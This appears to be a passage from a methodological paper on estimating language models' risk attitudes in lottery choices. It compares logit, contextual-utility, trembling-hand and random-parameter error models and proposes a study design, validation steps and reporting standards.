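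A language model that doesn't reason samples its choices through the same softmax step, so the logit is again the natural default. In *Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026), a logit curve described language models' answers in a similar task, which was to infer which of two boxes a coloured ball came from. The models answered 400 scenarios 20 times each at temperatures of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the estimated precision fell as the temperature rose. The task had correct answers, though, so it doesn't show that the logit suits risky choices. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) keeps the estimated precision of choice separate from the sampling temperature, which is sensible because temperature is only one influence on precision.

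The logit needs a tremble because a few careless answers can badly distort its estimates. The economist Tomáš Jagelka reports that, on a complex but common task, failing to account properly for inattention biases the estimated risk aversion of the median person by 50%. The logit also needs a term for the option's label, unless the researcher has already removed the effect of order. Contextual utility is a good alternative to test against the logit because it can describe several levels of stakes with one noise parameter. If it predicts as well as a logit with three noise scales, the extra scales aren't needed.

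When a reasoning model nearly always gives the same answer, the logit has almost no noise to measure. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found this in bandit tasks, where an agent repeatedly chooses between options and learns from the rewards. When neither option was better, estimates of the language models' learning rate were highly reliable, but the reliability of the precision parameter was about zero, apparently because choices were so consistent that the parameter had hit its ceiling. For such an agent, the trembling-hand model gives an interval for r and an error rate, without implying more precision than the data support. If one answer in 800 contradicts the best-fitting preference, w is about 0.25%.

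The alternative to a tremble model is a random-parameter model, in which r varies between calls because each chain of reasoning may weigh the risk differently. The two models predict unusual answers on different menus. Trembles should occur at the same rate on every menu, including those where one option is much better, whereas a varying r should produce unusual answers mainly on the menus next to the point where the agent switches from the gamble to the sure payment. With only two or three unusual answers, a study can't rule out either model, and more calls on those menus would help more than a more elaborate fit.

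An agent that acts over many steps, such as one that trades every day, can see its earlier choices and their results. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) compared people and language models on repeated choices and found that the models responded to recent events very differently from people, and that temperature had very little effect. A single r fitted to the overall share of safe choices would miss those responses, so the default specification includes the previous choice and its payoff. Winnings also accumulate, so the researcher has to decide whether utility depends on the payoff of one step or on the running total.

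In these data, an agent that repeats its choices out of habit can easily appear to have a risk attitude. Suppose an agent picks the safe or the risky option at random on its first step and repeats that choice for the remaining 19. Half of its episodes are entirely safe and half entirely risky, so a model that draws r once per episode fits perfectly, although the agent never considered the risk. To test for habit, the researcher can write the first step into the history, making it safe in half of the episodes and risky in the other half. A habitual agent will copy that choice. Standard errors also have to treat each episode as one observation. Fifty of these episodes contain 1,000 choices, but the standard error of the safe share is 7 percentage points, not the 1.6 that 1,000 independent choices would give.

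### Three menus that separate the models

Suppose an agent chooses a sure $7 over a 50-50 chance of $4 or $16 in 72% of calls. All the error models can produce that rate. The next table lists parameters that produce it under each model, with r = 2 (or a mean r of 2), and each model's resulting predictions for two other menus.

| Error model | $4 or $17 chosen over $4 or $16 | Sure $7 chosen over $4 or $16 | Sure $700 chosen over $400 or $1,600 |
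|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, s = 0.0142 | 53% | 72% | 50% |
| Contextual utility, s = 0.0757 | 53% | 72% | 72% |
| Trembling hand, w = 0.56 | 72% | 72% | 72% |
| Random parameter, τ = 0.45 | 100% | 72% | 72% |

In the first menu, both gambles are 50-50 and one dominates the other. Only the logit and contextual utility give the same prediction for this menu, and their predictions differ when the stakes are multiplied by 100. Adding a tremble to the random-parameter model would slightly lower its prediction of 100%. With 100 calls per menu, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 72% from 50% or 53%.

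For an agent with r below 1, a logit with one noise scale instead predicts fewer errors at the higher stakes.

Language models may well produce a pattern that isn't in the table, such as 100%, 72% and 50%. An agent could first check whether one option is at least as good as the other in every outcome, and compare utilities with error only if neither is. Its choices would follow a logit on ordinary menus, but no Fechner model would fit them on menus with a dominated option. A perfect score on the first menu therefore doesn't establish that r varies from call to call.

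The third menu is also ambiguous, because the agent's risk attitude may change with the stakes. Adding a sure payment of $600 helps to separate such a change from noise. In the logit, raising the stakes increases how often the agent takes the lower payment from 32% to 50%, and reduces how often it takes the higher one from 72% to 50%. If the agent has instead become more cautious, it should take each payment more often than its low-stakes equivalent.

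### A study design

The following design is for sampled choices from one language model that answers each question in a fresh session.

1. Offer a 50-50 chance of $4 or $16 against a sure $6, $7, $8, $9, $11, $12, $13 or $14. A CRRA agent is indifferent to these at values of r from 2.4 down to about −4.2. A risk-neutral agent takes four of the eight sure payments, so the list is balanced. Andersson and colleagues combined a balanced design with a model of the noise to reduce bias.

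2. Repeat all eight menus with payoffs 100 and 10,000 times larger. These payoffs are imaginary, which may matter. Foster notes that in Holt and Laury's experiments, larger hypothetical payoffs left people's risk aversion unchanged while larger real payoffs raised it, and that it is debatable whether a language model treats such a task as hypothetical.

3. Add two dominance menus at each level of stakes. One should have a large gap, such as a sure $17 against the gamble, and the other a small one, such as $4 or $17 against $4 or $16. The first measures trembles, and the second shows whether errors increase when the utilities are close.

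4. Add a gamble with different probabilities, such as a 20% chance of $30 and otherwise $5, against four sure payments. Keep these menus for prediction, along with the ordinary menus at the highest stakes.

5. Present every menu in both orders, 50 times each. The steps so far give 34 menus and 3,400 calls. A second wording doubles this to 6,800, still less than half of the 16,000 calls that Buchanan and Foster made to each closed model.

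6. Before making any calls, simulate the study. Generate choices from each error model with known parameters, fit every model to every simulated data set, and check that the correct one recovers r and predicts the held-out menus best. If two models do equally well whichever is true, the design can't separate them and needs other menus.

7. Collect the choices, fit the default and its rival without the held-out menus, and compare their predictions. Then repeat the simulation with the fitted parameters to see how large the prediction errors should be if the model is correct.

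The researcher should hold out whole menus. If the researcher instead holds out a random tenth of the calls, the remaining calls on the same menus already reveal the choice shares, so even a model with a badly wrong account of noise can predict them. To predict choices at the highest stakes, a logit with a separate noise scale for each stake level needs a rule fixed in advance, for example that the noise scale changes by the same factor with each hundredfold increase in stakes.

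The comparison in the last step matters because prediction can fail even when the model is right, as it did in Wilcox's simulations. Wilcox also found that comparing error models by how well they predict can be very misleading when the researcher fits the models to each person separately, with only 100 choices per person.

Buchanan and Foster selected menus to make their estimate precise. This is efficient if the assumed model is correct, but such menus may not be good at showing when it is wrong. A study that has to choose between error models should use some of its calls on menus where the models' predictions differ, even if those menus add little to the precision of r.

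### What to report

A study should always report its estimate of r in the same table as its noise estimate, with the noise expressed as choice shares on a familiar menu. The table should also include the tremble rate, the effect of labels, the temperature and the share of unusable answers.

A study that ranks several language models should report r under both the default and the rival error specifications, and count the pairs of models whose order changes. Twelve models, for example, form 66 pairs. If two pairs swap and both were nearly tied, the ranking is sound. If 20 swap, the data support at most a statement about the most and least cautious models. The ranking by raw share of safe choices is also worth reporting because it needs no error model, although noise affects it.

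Finally, the researcher should compare each fitted model with one that fits a separate probability to each menu, which gives the best possible fit. The usual test statistic is twice the difference in log-likelihood between the two. In the earlier example with sure payments of $6, $7 and $8, it is about 0.04 for the logit and 1.7 for the trembling hand, too small to reject either model. If the same shares came from 300 choices instead of 30, the statistics would be ten times larger. The trembling hand would then be clearly rejected, at about 17, but the logit would not, at less than 0.5.

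With many thousands of calls, this test will reject almost any simple model, including useful ones. A study should therefore also report the average difference between predicted and observed shares, in percentage points. An error model that is off by 2 points on every menu may be good enough for estimating r, but one that is off by 30 points at high stakes is not, even if it is accurate on most menus.
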